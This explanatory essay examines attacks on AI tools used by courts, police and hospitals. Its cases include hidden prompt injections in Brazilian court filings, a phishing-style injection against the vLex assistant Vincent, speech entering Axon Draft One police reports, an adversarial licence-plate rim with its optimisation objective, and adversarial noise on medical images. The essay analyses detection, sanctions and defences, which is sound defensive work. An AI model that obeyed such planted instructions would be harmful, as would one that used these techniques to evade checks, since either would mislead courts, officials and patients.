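Accounts differ on whose AI the lawyers were trying to fool. Ward (2026), in *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines*, says it was the court's, as does Jones Walker. But in Ward's translation, the instruction was to contest the petition only superficially and leave the supporting documents unchallenged. Contesting a petition is the defendant's role, not the court's, so the instruction makes most sense as a message to an AI tool that the defendant's lawyer might use to draft a reply. Estado de Minas allows for either target. Its article also promotes a detector that the company InteliLaw offers to lawyers, which gives the newspaper a reason to stress the danger to them, but the wording of the instruction also suggests that a lawyer's AI was the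 target.

The target of a hidden instruction matters in practice because Galileu protects only the court. The defendant's lawyer receives the same file and may put it into a different tool that has no screening. Spader likewise described Elliott's instruction as "aimed at whatever tool any reader might use".

Higher courts soon found cases too. The Superior Court of Justice (STJ) has the last word on federal law that doesn't involve the constitution. On 20 May 2026 its president, Herman Benjamin, ordered a police inquiry and an internal one after the court's technicians found petitions with hidden commands. The STJ's judges only consider appeals that meet certain basic requirements. Gazeta News' *STJ abre investigação por uso de IA para fraudar processos* (2026) reports that the hidden commands are meant to make the AI ignore the filters that reject appeals that don't meet these requirements.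 A filer could then get a hearing he wasn't entitled to.

Benjamin said the attempts had failed. Correio Braziliense's *STJ abre investigação sobre fraude para manipular IA da corte* (2026) quotes him as saying that the court's system, STJ Logos, already had specific commands that stop these tricks from working. If he meant instructions in the system's own prompt, the protection depends on the model following the court's text instead of the filer's, which developers can't guarantee. The court also mentioned layers of security but gave little detail. Two weeks later, its technology committee heard a preliminary analysis of how to detect prompt injection, according to STJ's *Ata da Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação* (2026). The STJ may well have been blocking hidden commands before it had a good way to count them.

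In September, the STJ's Sixth Panel found a command in a criminal appeal that told AI to read the petition in the defence's favour, and reported the matter to the bar and federal prosecutors. On the same day, the Second Panel fined a municipality 10% of the value of its case over white text in an appeal signed by its own attorney, which shows that filings from public bodies can also be untrusted input.

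The Supreme Federal Court, Brazil's highest, dealt with its first such case that month. A lawyer had used small white text in his appeal to ask AI tools to grant it. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, reports that the lawyer admitted this and said anguish had driven him to it. Justice Cristiano Zanin denied using AI for his votes but, like Spader, still treated the attempt as punishable. The fine was twice the monthly minimum wage.

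A few days later Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined another lawyer R$5,000. *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (Maia, 2026) identifies him as counsel for a man accused over the attacks on government buildings of 8 January 2023. Maria Shield, a security module in the court's AI platform, had detected a command in the petition's header to deny all GPT commands. This looks more like an attempt to stop a tool from working than to win the case. The lawyer said he hadn't known the text was there, but Moraes rejected the excuse.

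That excuse will sometimes be true. Lawyers reuse templates from the internet and drafts by other people, and Estado de Minas warns that a hidden command can be copied into a new petition along with them. Authentication identifies who filed a document, but that person may not have written every word in it. Holding the filer responsible for the whole document gives them a reason to check it.

### What the STJ's scan can show

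Later in 2026, the STJ's technical staff scanned nearly 6 million of the court's documents for hidden commands. The software flagged 116, and human reviewers confirmed hidden commands in 40 of those. Veja's *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* attributes these figures to Luis Felipe Salomão, who had succeeded Benjamin as president.

That is about 7 confirmed cases per million documents and about 34% of the flags. The other 76 flags may have had innocent causes. Schlegel mentions that failed redactions and leftover boilerplate can put invisible text in a legal document.

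The 34% is the share of flags that were correct. Reviewers looked only at flagged documents, so their results don't show how many hidden commands the software missed. If the software catches nine commands in ten, the 40 confirmed cases came from a total of about 44, and it missed about 4. If it catches one in ten, the total was 400 and it missed 360. The court would see the same 116 flags and 40 confirmations in both cases.

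Reading a random sample of the unflagged documents wouldn't settle the question unless the sample were very large. If 360 commands remained among 6 million documents, a sample of 10,000 would contain 0.6 commands on average, and more than half of such samples would contain none. The court would learn more by planting many kinds of commands in test documents and counting how many the software finds, though the result would hold only for those kinds.

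The STJ has one source of cases that is independent of its own scan. GZH's *STJ abre investigação sobre manipulação de inteligência artificial em processos* (2026) reports that in May a group of lawyers from Brasília told four of the court's judges about 11 cases, already decided, that showed signs of hidden commands. The overlap between the lawyers' list and the scan's would give a rough idea of how much the scan misses. If the software also flagged ten of the 11, it probably misses little of this kind. If it flagged only two, it would be catching about 18% of cases, and the 40 confirmed so far would imply a total of about 220. Eleven cases are too few for more than a guess, and the commands that lawyers can spot may also be the ones that software finds most easily.

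A more sensitive search would miss fewer commands but raise more false alarms. The extra reading would be manageable, since reviewers had only 116 documents to read out of 6 million, and flagging ten times as many would give them 1,160.

The count of 40 is also a count of attempts. It says nothing about whether any of them changed a summary or a ruling.

### Whether sanctions deter

Spader believed that people would keep hiding instructions if courts left them unpunished. Brazil's courts have taken the same view. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a note to judges in the state of Minas Gerais, classifies the practice as a new form of bad-faith litigation. Courts know who files each document, so they can punish an attacker when the owner of an anonymous chat window can't.

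How well this deters depends heavily on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a case is worth V, a hidden instruction raises the chance of winning it by g if nobody notices, the court notices with probability d, and the fine is F. If detection also cancels the advantage, the trick pays when

(1 − d) × g × V > d × F

In Parauapebas the fine was a tenth of the amount in dispute, so F = 0.1 × V. A hidden instruction therefore pays when g, the improvement in the filer's chances, is greater than 0.1 × d / (1 − d), where d is the share of attempts the court detects. If the court detects half of all attempts, the instruction has to improve the filer's chances by more than 10 percentage points. If the court detects 90%, the improvement has to exceed 90 points, which is hardly possible, but if it detects only 10%, about 1 point is enough.

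A fixed fine deters less in a large case. For a claim of about R$840,000, like the one in Parauapebas, a fine of R$5,000 with a detection rate of one half would put the threshold at only 0.6 points. However, the calculation includes only money and treats lawyer and client as one person. The suspension or a criminal charge may well matter more to a lawyer than the fine, though suspension could not deter Elliott, who had no licence.

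Lawyers may have filed some of the documents in the later rulings before they heard of the Parauapebas fine, so those rulings don't show that the fine failed to deter anyone. The scan doesn't help either, because its catch rate, d in the formula, is unknown. Salomão also noted that Brazil has 18,000 judges in 5,000 judicial districts. A filer may expect less scrutiny in a small district court than in Brasília.

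### The National Council of Justice's technical note

Sanctions come after the fact, so a court that uses AI also needs a system that can read a dishonest filing safely. On 9 June 2026, Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees court administration, approved guidance on this in *Nota Técnica N. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026*. The note distinguishes attacks that make a system leak secrets from attacks that change how it behaves. An attack that slants a summary is of the second kind, which is harder to catch.

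The Council starts from the position that systems should treat every petition, attachment, scanned image and piece of file metadata as potentially untrusted outside data, and mark it as such before a model receives it. This applies equally to filings from respected law firms and from strangers, which makes sense because a document may pass through many hands.

The next step is extraction, which ordinarily discards the details that reveal hidden text. The Council therefore wants systems to record the text's size, colour, contrast with the background, position on the page, layer and opacity, and whether another object covers it. Systems should also record which document and page each passage came from. The Council prefers that a separate system do this work, so that the model that writes the answer never handles the raw file.

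The system can use those details to separate the text a person would see in normal reading from suspect content. It bases summaries and searches mainly on the visible text. It marks tiny type, white words on a white page, comments, unusual metadata and anything outside the visible area as suspect and keeps them out of the model's main input.

Removing all invisible text from scanned documents would leave the model with nothing to read, because their OCR text is hidden behind the page image. A system could instead turn each page into an image, run OCR on it, and treat words that appear only in the file's stored text as suspect. Spader did roughly this by hand when he compared a printout with a file. Both methods would miss pale grey text or a visible instruction in an appendix.

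The Council wants court systems to preserve suspect text rather than delete it, record where it was and why it was set aside, and let a person review it. If the system detects a hidden instruction, the court should certify this in the case record so that the judge and both parties know. The judge still decides what to do about the filer.

The last group of measures limits what the model can produce. A fixed filter outside the model blocks passwords, confidential data and fragments of the court's own instructions. A tool meant only for summaries shouldn't write phrases such as "I find for the plaintiff", so the filter can also block those or send them to a person. The Council also recommends set formats, in which a summary would have fields for the main facts, the requests, the legal grounds and the points in dispute, preferably with the page that supports each entry. A classification would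 include the model's confidence and the alternatives.

The Council concedes in the note that these checks have limits, since a summary can look formally impartial and still have been contaminated by a hidden instruction. Suppose an employer's defence makes five arguments, the strongest being that the worker sued too late, and a hidden instruction in the worker's papers directs the tool to omit that one. The summary presents the other four fairly, fills in every field and cites the right pages. It passes the filter because it contains no forbidden phrase. A reader can use the page references to check what the summary includes, but has to read the defence itself to discover what the summary omits, which is the work the court bought the tool to save.

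A court that suspects a particular passage can test for this by running the tool on the file with and without the passage and comparing the summaries. In its advice on incidents, the Council asks courts to keep the model version, the instructions in force and the logs of inputs and outputs, which would make the test possible. The summaries may differ a little by chance, so a careful test would repeat each run several times.

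The Council does not rely on human review to fill the gap either. It warns that when there are many cases, supervision may become a formality unless reviewers are trained and can see the sources, the logs and the suspect passages. This concern is reasonable for a system in which reviewers are mostly expected to agree.

The guidance's main weakness is the order of its measures. It says that security begins with how a system extracts and prepares documents, yet its first level covers only documentation, logs, human supervision and basic output controls. Safe extraction and the separation of suspect text appear only at the next level, so a court could complete the first and still pass white text to its model. The Council proposes stages because it fears that courts told to do everything at once would run into technical and budget problems and comply only formally. It also proposes to start with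 the most exposed systems. Even so, a basic check for white or tiny type seems cheap enough to include at the first level.

### Cleaning a file without destroying the record

A court has to keep a filing as the party submitted it, because the hidden text may be the only proof of an attempted fraud, and an appeal court may need to see exactly what the lower court received. But the safest file for a model is one with the hidden text removed. The Council resolves this with two versions, an intact original for the record and a cleaned text for the model.

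Cleaning the files creates a smaller problem, because the software may mistake a footnote in small grey type for hidden text. Part of an honest party's argument would then disappear from everything the court's AI produces, and the party would have no way of knowing. That is a good reason to certify each removal in the record, where the party can object. A court that removed text silently would be altering what the parties said, which is a milder version of the wrong that Spader punished.

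The intact original also remains dangerous to other AI systems that read it. 404 Media downloaded Elliott's motion from the court's website and found the instructions still in it, and any opposing lawyer's software would find them too. Quoting the instructions in a ruling puts them in visible text, where a search for white type won't catch them but the next model to process the case file will read them. The Council's suggested certificate avoids this by listing the document, the kind of hidden content, what the system did with it, the time, and the model version. It doesn't call for the instructions' wording, which can stay in a protected log. However, a judge who explains a sanction in public will often want to quote the instructions, as Spader did, and the public has a fair interest in seeing them.

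### Vincent, a legal assistant with no screening

Lawyers also read their opponents' documents, and their AI tools may have none of these protections. Vincent is an AI assistant on vLex, a legal research platform that more than 200,000 law firms, bar associations and governments use. In December 2025, researchers at the security company PromptArmor hid a fake witness quotation in a document. When a user asked Vincent for the document's direct quotations, it reproduced the fake one, which contained the attackers' web address. A fake vLex login screen then appeared over the chat window and would have sent anything the user typed into it to the attackers. Jones Walker's account doesn't mention any real victims, and vLex fixed the flaw after PromptArmor reported it.

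The attack worked when Vincent supplied a quotation, as the user had asked. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents might not have helped, because the harm came from the way the chat window displayed the model's answer. The researchers also found that more complex attacks were possible, including one that sent data out without a click from the user.

Two of the measures that the Council later recommended would probably have stopped the test attack. Separating visible from hidden text would have kept the false quotation from reaching the model, and a strict output format would have limited the window to plain text instead of a working login screen. The output format would have helped even if the attackers had put their quotation in visible text.

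Jones Walker advises firms to rank their AI tools by what the tools can do with their output, since the same hidden paragraph can cause one tool to skew a summary and another to leak a password. It also advises firms to ask each vendor what the product strips from an uploaded file, what it flags, and whether it logs the flags. A firm that gets no clear answer should probably assume that its tool will read whatever the other side put in the file.

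## Police recordings, plate readers and face searches

A police officer wears the body camera, the department stores the recordings, and outsiders normally can't replace them. In that respect the channel is better protected than a court's filing portal. But the camera records whatever happens around it, so anyone within earshot can add words to the recording. The police don't control the scene being recorded, which was also the problem with the altered stop sign that Li described.

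This mattered less when only people used the footage. Some police departments now use language models to turn it into written reports, and prosecutors typically rely on police reports.

### From speech to a draft report

Axon, a large supplier of police equipment, sells a program called Draft One that writes reports from body-camera audio. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the steps. When the officer stops recording, the camera's audio goes to Axon's evidence store, where software transcribes it. Five minutes later he can request a draft. He selects one or more recordings, enters the incident type, the severity of the charge and whether he made an arrest, and chooses a length of about 200 to 800 words. He can also dictate or type extra details. The model writes a narrative, in the first person unless the department has chosen otherwise.

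The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that investigated Draft One in 2025, describes the model as a variant of ChatGPT that works only from what people said, not from the video. A draft therefore can't include anything that nobody said aloud, and it has bracketed gaps where officers should add what they saw.

Because the model has no images to work from, Axon advises officers to talk more. It tells them to describe what they observe and decide, repeat what people tell them, and translate foreign speech. This probably improves the drafts, but it also makes the officer one of the people who write to the channel, and he may have something to gain. Suppose he says "he's reaching for my belt" while a handcuffed man stands still. The transcript will contain the claim, and the model can't check it against a picture.

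Draft One also accepts any audio or video file that the evidence store can play, including files from other devices. If a department loads a witness's phone video into the store and an officer uses Draft One to draft a report from it, the entire input comes from someone outside the police.

### The officer who turned into a frog

In December 2025, FOX 13's *Ribbit ribbit! Artificial Intelligence programs used by Heber City police claim officer* reported that Draft One, an AI program used by the Heber City, Utah, police department, had written a police report in which an officer turned into a frog. The department's Sergeant Keel explained that the software had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background.

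The same story describes a traffic stop that police staged to show the reporters how a rival program, Code Four, works. The stop had nothing to do with the frog, but Carscoops later wrote that the officer became a frog "during a stop". Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* kept the film and the scene but didn't name a product.

The earliest version of the story comes from West Jordan. The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) reports that Heber City's police chief, Parker Sever, told it to the city council in late October, before his department began its own trial in early November. He had heard it from his son-in-law, who works for the West Jordan police. In the report he described, the officer turned into a frog and a magic book began granting wishes. Sever said "Harry Potter" had been on television.

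There was probably one incident, in West Jordan, and the details changed as people retold it. Keel's account counts against this, since he spoke of what "we learned" from the mistake, and two Utah departments could have had the same accident within a few weeks, with different films. If the incident was West Jordan's, the product is unknown, because The Park Record doesn't name the program that department used.

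The frog and the wish-granting book may have come from a setting in Draft One rather than from a television. The optional setting inserts absurd sentences into a draft to make sure the officer reads it. One of Axon's examples is a spy network that turns out to be a group of highly trained squirrels. Heber City had the setting switched off during its trial, according to The Park Record, but nobody has reported whether West Jordan used it. None of these news stories includes the transcript, which would show whether the words came from a film.

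The episode didn't put Heber City off. By May 2026 its officers were using AI to write reports from body-camera footage, and Sever told KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026) that he thought the results were better than what officers had written before. (KPCW notes that the city helps fund the station.)

### What anyone near a camera can say

If a film did cause the error, its words went from a loudspeaker to the microphone, into the transcript, and then into the model's input. A person in the same room could use the same route by speaking loudly enough for the microphone to pick up the words, without an account, a password or any knowledge of the software.

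Someone being recorded might well have a reason to say something false. A suspect could call his companion by a false name, or loudly describe a punch that nobody threw. A neighbour with a grudge could say that the man next door always carries a knife. People have always been able to lie to the police, but an officer writing his own report would put "the neighbour said" in front of the claim. The frog case suggests that a model may leave those words out, because somebody in a film talked about a frog and the draft report stated it as something that had happened to the officer.

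Even truthful speech can lose its meaning this way. EFF asks how the software handles "yeah" when a person says it throughout a conversation just to show he is listening, and whether the draft would record this as agreement or a confession.

Because the transcript enters a language model as text, a speaker could also try prompt injection, for instance by saying that the report should describe him as cooperative. Readers can't tell from Draft One's manual whether the software would follow such an instruction.

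The coverage of the frog describes an accident, and neither it nor EFF's article reports a deliberate attempt to plant words in a police report or a controlled test of one. FOX 13 staged its mock stop to demonstrate the product, not to plant words in the report. A department could run a proper test with little effort. It could act out the same encounter twice, once with a planted sentence from a bystander, generate twenty drafts from each recording, and count how many state the planted claim as fact. The test would need many drafts because a model can write up the same audio differently each time.

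Proof that a recording is unaltered wouldn't help here, since the bystander really did speak. Video might help, because Code Four uses the picture as well as the sound and could in principle detect that a voice comes from a television. But a program that processes video may also read text that appears in it, which would let people write to the channel with a poster or a T-shirt.

### Plates made to fool the reader

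An automatic licence-plate reader is a camera with software that finds the plate on a passing car and turns it into text. Police use them to trace vehicles, and toll operators use them to send bills. Every driver supplies part of the input, and drivers who don't want to pay a toll or be traced have a motive to spoil it.

Many published attacks on plate readers alter the image after the camera has taken it, so a driver couldn't use them. Attacks on the plate itself are harder. *Spot Evasion Attacks* (2019) explains that a pattern designed on a computer becomes heavily distorted in the physical world, where the light and viewpoint keep changing.

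*Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (Kalidasu and Ganapathy, 2026) tested how well a driver with little money or expertise could attack a plate reader. A patterned poster, about 21 by 43 cm, was printed and mounted behind the plate, forming a visible rim without covering any of the plate. The materials cost under $100, and ChatGPT and Claude wrote all the code.

Their target was fast-alpr, a free plate reader that works in two stages. One model draws a box around the plate and a second reads the characters inside the box. The attack aims at both. If the first model draws its box around the whole rim, the second has to read the rim's pattern along with the plate. The researchers adjusted the colours of the rim to minimise

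(detection loss + reading loss) / 2 + 2.5 × roughness

The detection loss gets smaller as the box expands to fit the rim and as the first model's confidence in the detection falls. The reading loss gets smaller as the second model's output gets closer to a wrong number the attacker has chosen. Roughness measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, and penalising it produces larger shapes that survive printing. During training, the software also bent the rim to match the angle of the plate in each of 240 photographs. In digital tests, leaving out either the roughness penalty or the bending roughly doubled the number of plates that fast-alpr read correctly. The finished rims contained shapes resembling "w", "3" and "M", so they seem to work partly by adding extra characters for the second model to read.

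The researchers made one plate rim to prevent correct readings and another to make the reader report a particular plate number that differed from the real one by two characters. They photographed the car with a phone from up to 50 feet away and up to 20 feet to either side, in four kinds of light, and with a drone from above in sunlight. Across all the photographs, the first rim reduced correct readings by 49.2%, and the second produced the chosen number 13.8% of the time. The first rim worked best in full sun, where it reduced correct readings by 60%, and the second worked best at dusk, where it produced the chosen number 17.8% of the time. When the researchers pasted the first rim into the photographs digitally, it reduced correct readings by 72.5%, which fits the warning about distortion.

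At night with a camera flash, the first rim helped the reader, raising correct readings by 35%. Plates reflect light straight back, so under a flash the plate looked bright against the dull poster. Kalidasu and Ganapathy think the rim then only helped the first model find the plate. They expect printing the rim on reflective sheeting would prevent this, but they didn't try it. A plate reader with its own light might defeat the paper version in the same way.

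With a 60% reduction in correct reads, the rim would be a fair way to dodge a toll but a poor way to avoid being traced across a city. The reduction is relative, so a reader that normally gets 80 plates in 100 right would still get 32 right. A driver who passes one toll camera would then escape about two times in three. If he passes five police cameras and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one reads his plate is 1 − 0.68⁵, or about 85%. Passing more cameras would help a driver who wants to impersonate another car, because a single success creates a record that puts that car at the scene.

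The test covered one car, one plate and one free reader, and the attackers had full access to the reader's models. Kalidasu and Ganapathy don't claim that the rims would work on anything else. They also cite a higher success rate from an earlier experiment, in which Zha and co-authors shone spots of light onto a plate and got the reader to output a chosen number 91.4% of the time. However, Texas forbids lit devices that make a plate hard to read.

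Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue that their license plate rim is legal in Texas because the state's ban on coatings, stickers and insignia applies to the plate itself, and courts have objected to frames only when they covered the plate's text. This is their own reading of the statute and the cases, and they don't report a court ruling on a rim like theirs.

Florida's law is broader. The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to offenses involving motor vehicles* (2025), in force since 1 October 2025, keeps a ban on putting material "onto or around" a plate if it interferes with the plate's legibility or detectability, or with the ability to record its details. Knowingly doing this is now a misdemeanour rather than a non-criminal traffic offence. Buying or owning a device made to hide or switch plates is also a misdemeanour, making or selling one is a more serious misdemeanour, and using one to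 commit a crime or escape arrest is a felony. Casselberry police told FOX 35 Orlando (*New Florida license plate law*) that one purpose of the law is to make sure automated systems can read plates.

The word "around" seems to cover the rim. A defence lawyer could still point out that a person can read the plate and the camera records it in every detail, so only the software fails. "Detectability" is probably the prosecutor's best word, since the rim is designed to lower the software's confidence that it has found a plate.

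The people Florida was targeting mostly use cruder methods, such as a device that flips the plate out of sight. These methods also work on more kinds of reader. A driver who screws on a copy of somebody else's plate will defeat even the most accurate software, because the software reads the false number correctly. Kalidasu and Ganapathy list technical defences against their attack, such as compressing and re-sharpening each image before the model reads it, but these don't help against a copied plate. A person who looks at the photograph might notice that the number belongs to a different model of car, and would probably also notice the rim, which looks very odd.

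### Face searches with pictures the police have altered

In a face search, the police themselves may tamper with the input. The software compares a picture of an unknown person, called a probe photo, with a database of images such as mugshots and returns a ranked list of candidates. A detective who gets no useful candidates can alter the probe photo and search again.

FOX 5 NY's *NYPD defends how it uses facial-recognition tech* reports that Clare Garvie of Georgetown University got 3,700 pages on the New York Police Department's use of facial recognition through a lawsuit, after waiting more than two years. The best-known case in her 2019 report, "Garbage In, Garbage Out", began on 28 April 2017, when a shop's camera recorded a man who appeared to be stealing beer. The image was pixelated, and the search found nothing useful. A detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson,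 so the detectives searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead. CBS News' *NYPD Used Woody Harrelson Photo To Find Lookalike Beer Thief* reports that this search returned several possible matches and led to an arrest. The department also used a picture of a New York Knicks player to look for a man wanted for assault.

Two people who both look like Harrelson may not look like each other. The thief may have had Harrelson's forehead, for example, and the arrested man his jaw. The software measured how much each candidate looked like Harrelson and had no information about the thief.

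The department's detectives also edited real probe photos. They replaced a suspect's open mouth with the closed lips of a model found through Google, and closed eyes with somebody else's open ones. They mirrored half a face to make a whole one, drew in a missing cheek and chin with a cloning tool, and merged photographs of two people who looked alike. The search software can't distinguish the original parts from the edited ones. If 60% of the face is the suspect's and a detective supplied the rest, a 95% confidence score describes how closely the candidate resembles the edited picture, not the suspect.

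At least half a dozen American police departments allowed face searches with sketches drawn from a witness's description. In a 2013 experiment, researchers used sketches to search a database of 10,000 photographs for the 200 best matches. The right person was among them in 4.1% of searches with hand-drawn sketches and 6.7% with sketches composed from standard features. That was only two or three times better than picking 200 people at random, which would have included the right person 2% of the time. In a 2014 government test, the best program searched 640,000 photographs and put the right person in its top 50 about 27% of the time. But the artists in that test had drawn their sketches while looking at the photographs, which a police artist can't do.

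Human review is a weak check on these searches because an analyst who has only a sketch can confirm that a candidate resembles it, but not that the sketch resembles the culprit. Under New York's rules, a match is only a lead and can't by itself justify an arrest. In one case, though, officers texted a witness a single photograph from the search, asked "Is this the guy…?", and made the arrest when the witness agreed.

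In its defense, the department told FOX 5 NY that its searches had helped to identify murderers, rapists and burglars. That may well be true, but some of those searches used ordinary photographs. Face searches contributed to 2,878 arrests in New York between October 2011 and April 2017, and the records don't show how many of them involved an edited picture.

Some rules have tightened since. A 2020 Washington State law restricts the input by barring police from running sketches through face recognition, or from substantially manipulating an image in ways the software's supplier didn't intend. Detroit requires better evidence after a match. In 2024 it settled a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest by agreeing that its police wouldn't arrest anyone on a face match alone, or on a photo line-up that followed directly from one. Neither rule applies in New York. Garvie also wanted departments to keep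 every version of an edited probe photo for the defence and to compare candidates only with the original, which would be useful even where editing remains legal.

### What an officer's review can catch

Unlike the analyst with a sketch, an officer who reviews an AI draft can check it against the original recording, which Draft One can show next to the text. But the recording only helps if the officer plays it, and the program's main attraction is speed. Sever told KPCW that a report that used to take an hour now takes about ten minutes. An officer can't rewatch a forty-minute encounter in that time, so he will mostly compare the draft with his memory.

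Before an officer can use the drafted text, he has to sign a statement. Axon's default version has him confirm that the report accurately represents his recollection. In some departments he may not be able to check the draft against the footage, because when an administrator creates a new type of user account, Axon's default lets its holders read transcripts and generate drafts but not watch the footage.

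An officer's memory is good enough to catch an absurd error in a draft report, such as the mention of a frog. It is much less reliable on whether the suspect or his brother said "I told you to leave it in the car" when the officer had his back to both of them. The officer may not even have understood the words. Heber City's officers now use body cameras that translate speech during traffic stops, so what an officer remembers of a conversation in Spanish may be the output of another model. If that translation was wrong, his memory will match the error in the draft.

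Reading the draft can also change what the officer remembers. David Ferguson, who heads Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers, told The Park Record that people who compare notes tend to absorb each other's observations, and he expects the same to happen with software. The officer could then sincerely testify in court to something he never noticed at the time, and a second check by the same officer wouldn't catch this.

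Axon's safeguards are mostly aimed at officers who don't read the draft at all. If a department switches on the planted errors, an officer can't copy or submit the text until he has removed them. But he can skim for an obvious error, such as a sentence about squirrels, without checking any facts. Another setting requires him to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Moving words around counts as a change, so he can meet this requirement just by reordering sentences. The setting may also make him rewrite a draft that was already right. EFF also found that a bug had let officers get round the safeguards at least three times.

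These settings also take time. The sheriff's office in Summit County, which borders Heber City's county, tried Draft One with six deputies for 90 days. Sergeant Skyler Talbot considered the planted errors essential, but with them switched on the program saved too little time to justify its price, and the office dropped it. Heber City's chief hadn't heard of the setting when The Park Record asked him about it. If Summit County's experience is typical, other departments save some of their time because their officers do less checking.

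Sever relies partly on supervisors, who have to review each report for completeness and accuracy, and on the records staff who see it afterwards. Both can send back a report that makes no sense or leaves something out, but they weren't at the scene, so they can't tell a plausible false sentence from a true one.

Draft One is also blocked by default for felonies and for incidents that end in an arrest, where a mistake would do the most harm, but departments can lift the block. The block depends on the officer, who enters the charge and whether he made an arrest. If he is blocked after entering a felony, he can change his answer and get a draft, but the program's log will show the change.

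The logs used to record little. In July 2025, EFF complained that a department couldn't export a list of the officers who used Draft One, and that the original draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager had said publicly that this was deliberate, because the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers. If a finished report contained a false statement, no record would show whether it came from the model or the officer.

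Axon has since fixed part of this. Its 2026 guide describes a report on use across a whole department and an option, planned for December 2025, to keep the first draft before the officer edits it. Axon says it added the option, which is off by default, because of new legislation. EFF had pointed out that Draft One couldn't comply with California's SB 524, which required police to disclose any use of AI in a report and to keep the first draft for as long as the report itself. California enacted the bill in October 2025. Utah's less strict law requires a report written with generative AI to carry a disclaimer and its author to certify that he checked it for accuracy.

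Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, have gone further than either state. EFF reports that they refuse any police narrative written with the help of AI, though they hope to change their minds as the technology improves.

Keeping the first draft is the more useful of California's two requirements, because it lets a defence lawyer see what the officer changed. But the draft won't always show where a false statement came from. If the statement also appears in the transcript, the lawyer can play the recording and hear whether it came from a suspect, a bystander or a television. If it doesn't, the model may have invented it, or the officer may have dictated it while generating the draft. Axon logs that an officer dictated details but doesn't store what the officer said.

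## Hospital diagnostic tools

A diagnostic tool that reads only medical images, such as CT scans, doesn't necessarily have a trusted input channel. Hospital staff book the scan and position the patient, and a machine produces the image, so a passer-by can't add anything to it by standing near the scanner, as he could by talking into a police officer's microphone. But the hospital isn't a single sender. A scan passes through several computers and is handled by many people before anyone makes a diagnosis, and some of those people stand to gain or lose money.

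### From scanner to diagnosis

When a patient arrives for a scan, a technician checks her identity against details that an administrative assistant entered. The scanner's workstation, typically a Windows PC, saves the scan in DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, and sends it across the hospital's network to an image archive. A radiologist opens the scan from the archive and writes a report for the patient's doctor. If the hospital uses a diagnostic model, the model processes a copy of the same file, sometimes on an outside company's servers, and the radiologist or doctor sees its output.

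*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) maps the weak points of this network. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) considers what a doctor could do to the camera. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) also covers images from other clinics and the connection to an outside AI supplier.

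| Point on the route | What someone could change | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Booking | The appointment or laboratory result that brings a chosen patient in | Anyone who takes over the assistant's PC, which also receives outside email |
| Camera lens, for photographs of the eye | What the camera records | The doctor who runs the camera |
| Scanner's workstation | Scans before they leave the room | A false repair technician, an insider, or malware |
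| Cable to the archive | Scans in transit | Anyone who can plug in a small device unobserved |
| Image archive | Stored scans | Staff with a password, or outsiders if the archive is on the internet |
| Discs and transfers from other clinics | Whole files | The patient, the other clinic, or anyone who handles the disc |
| Connection to the AI tool | The image, or the question sent with it | An interceptor, a malicious browser extension, or someone at the supplier |
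| Radiologist's viewing program | What appears on the screen | Malware on the radiologist's computer |

Hospital staff could carry out several of these changes themselves. Mirsky and colleagues cite a 2018 Verizon report that attributed 56% of cyber attacks on healthcare to insiders. Knowing that an image came from hospital staff therefore authenticates its source but does not show that the staff were honest.

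### Doctors, insurers and drug companies with a reason to cheat

A dermatologist in Florida received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. American dermatologists earn a fee for each procedure, necessary or not. In their 2018 preprint, Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that tries to prevent such abuse by requiring a model to confirm, from a photograph of the skin, that surgery is needed. A dishonest dermatologist could turn each photograph into an adversarial example so that the model always agreed with him. He wouldn't have to break into any computer system, because he takes the photographs himself. If he chose borderline cases, on which specialists disagree, a human reviewer could hardly prove that anything was wrong.

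Someone trying to deceive an insurer could send it a photograph of another person's melanoma. But photographs of skin and retinas, like X-rays, are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so the insurer could detect the swap by comparing each image with the patient's earlier ones. A photograph of the patient's own skin with adversarial noise added would pass this check because it would still match the earlier images.

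The insurer might cheat as well. If the rules required it to pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirmed diabetic eye disease, it could add noise to mildly positive images and pay for fewer operations. A drug company might do the same to the scans in a clinical trial if the regulator let a model measure how far the tumours had shrunk. The preprint cites an estimate that the median cancer drug earns $1.67 billion within four years of approval.

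A partly different team, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), published the argument in *Science* the next year as *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*. The paper concentrates on fraud, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2019), where two of the team worked. It also extends the argument to written records, where a few well-chosen synonyms might fool an algorithm that rates a patient's risk of opioid abuse. That algorithm was hypothetical, like the skin and eye examples.

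The attacks worked well in the laboratory. For the preprint, the researchers built three classifiers, which detected diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma with 91%, 95% and 88% accuracy. Imperceptible noise reduced all three to 0% when the attacker had full access to the model. When the attacker had only a separately trained model of the same design, accuracy fell to 0.01% for the eye photographs, 15% for the X-rays and 38% for the skin photographs. In *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of such attacks on eye images, Zbrzezny and Grzybowski (2023) report that medical images have proved easier to attack than everyday photographs. They also describe a more robust kind of model that detects particular signs of disease in the eye. An attack that reduced an ordinary network's accuracy by 45% reduced this model's accuracy by 0.6%.

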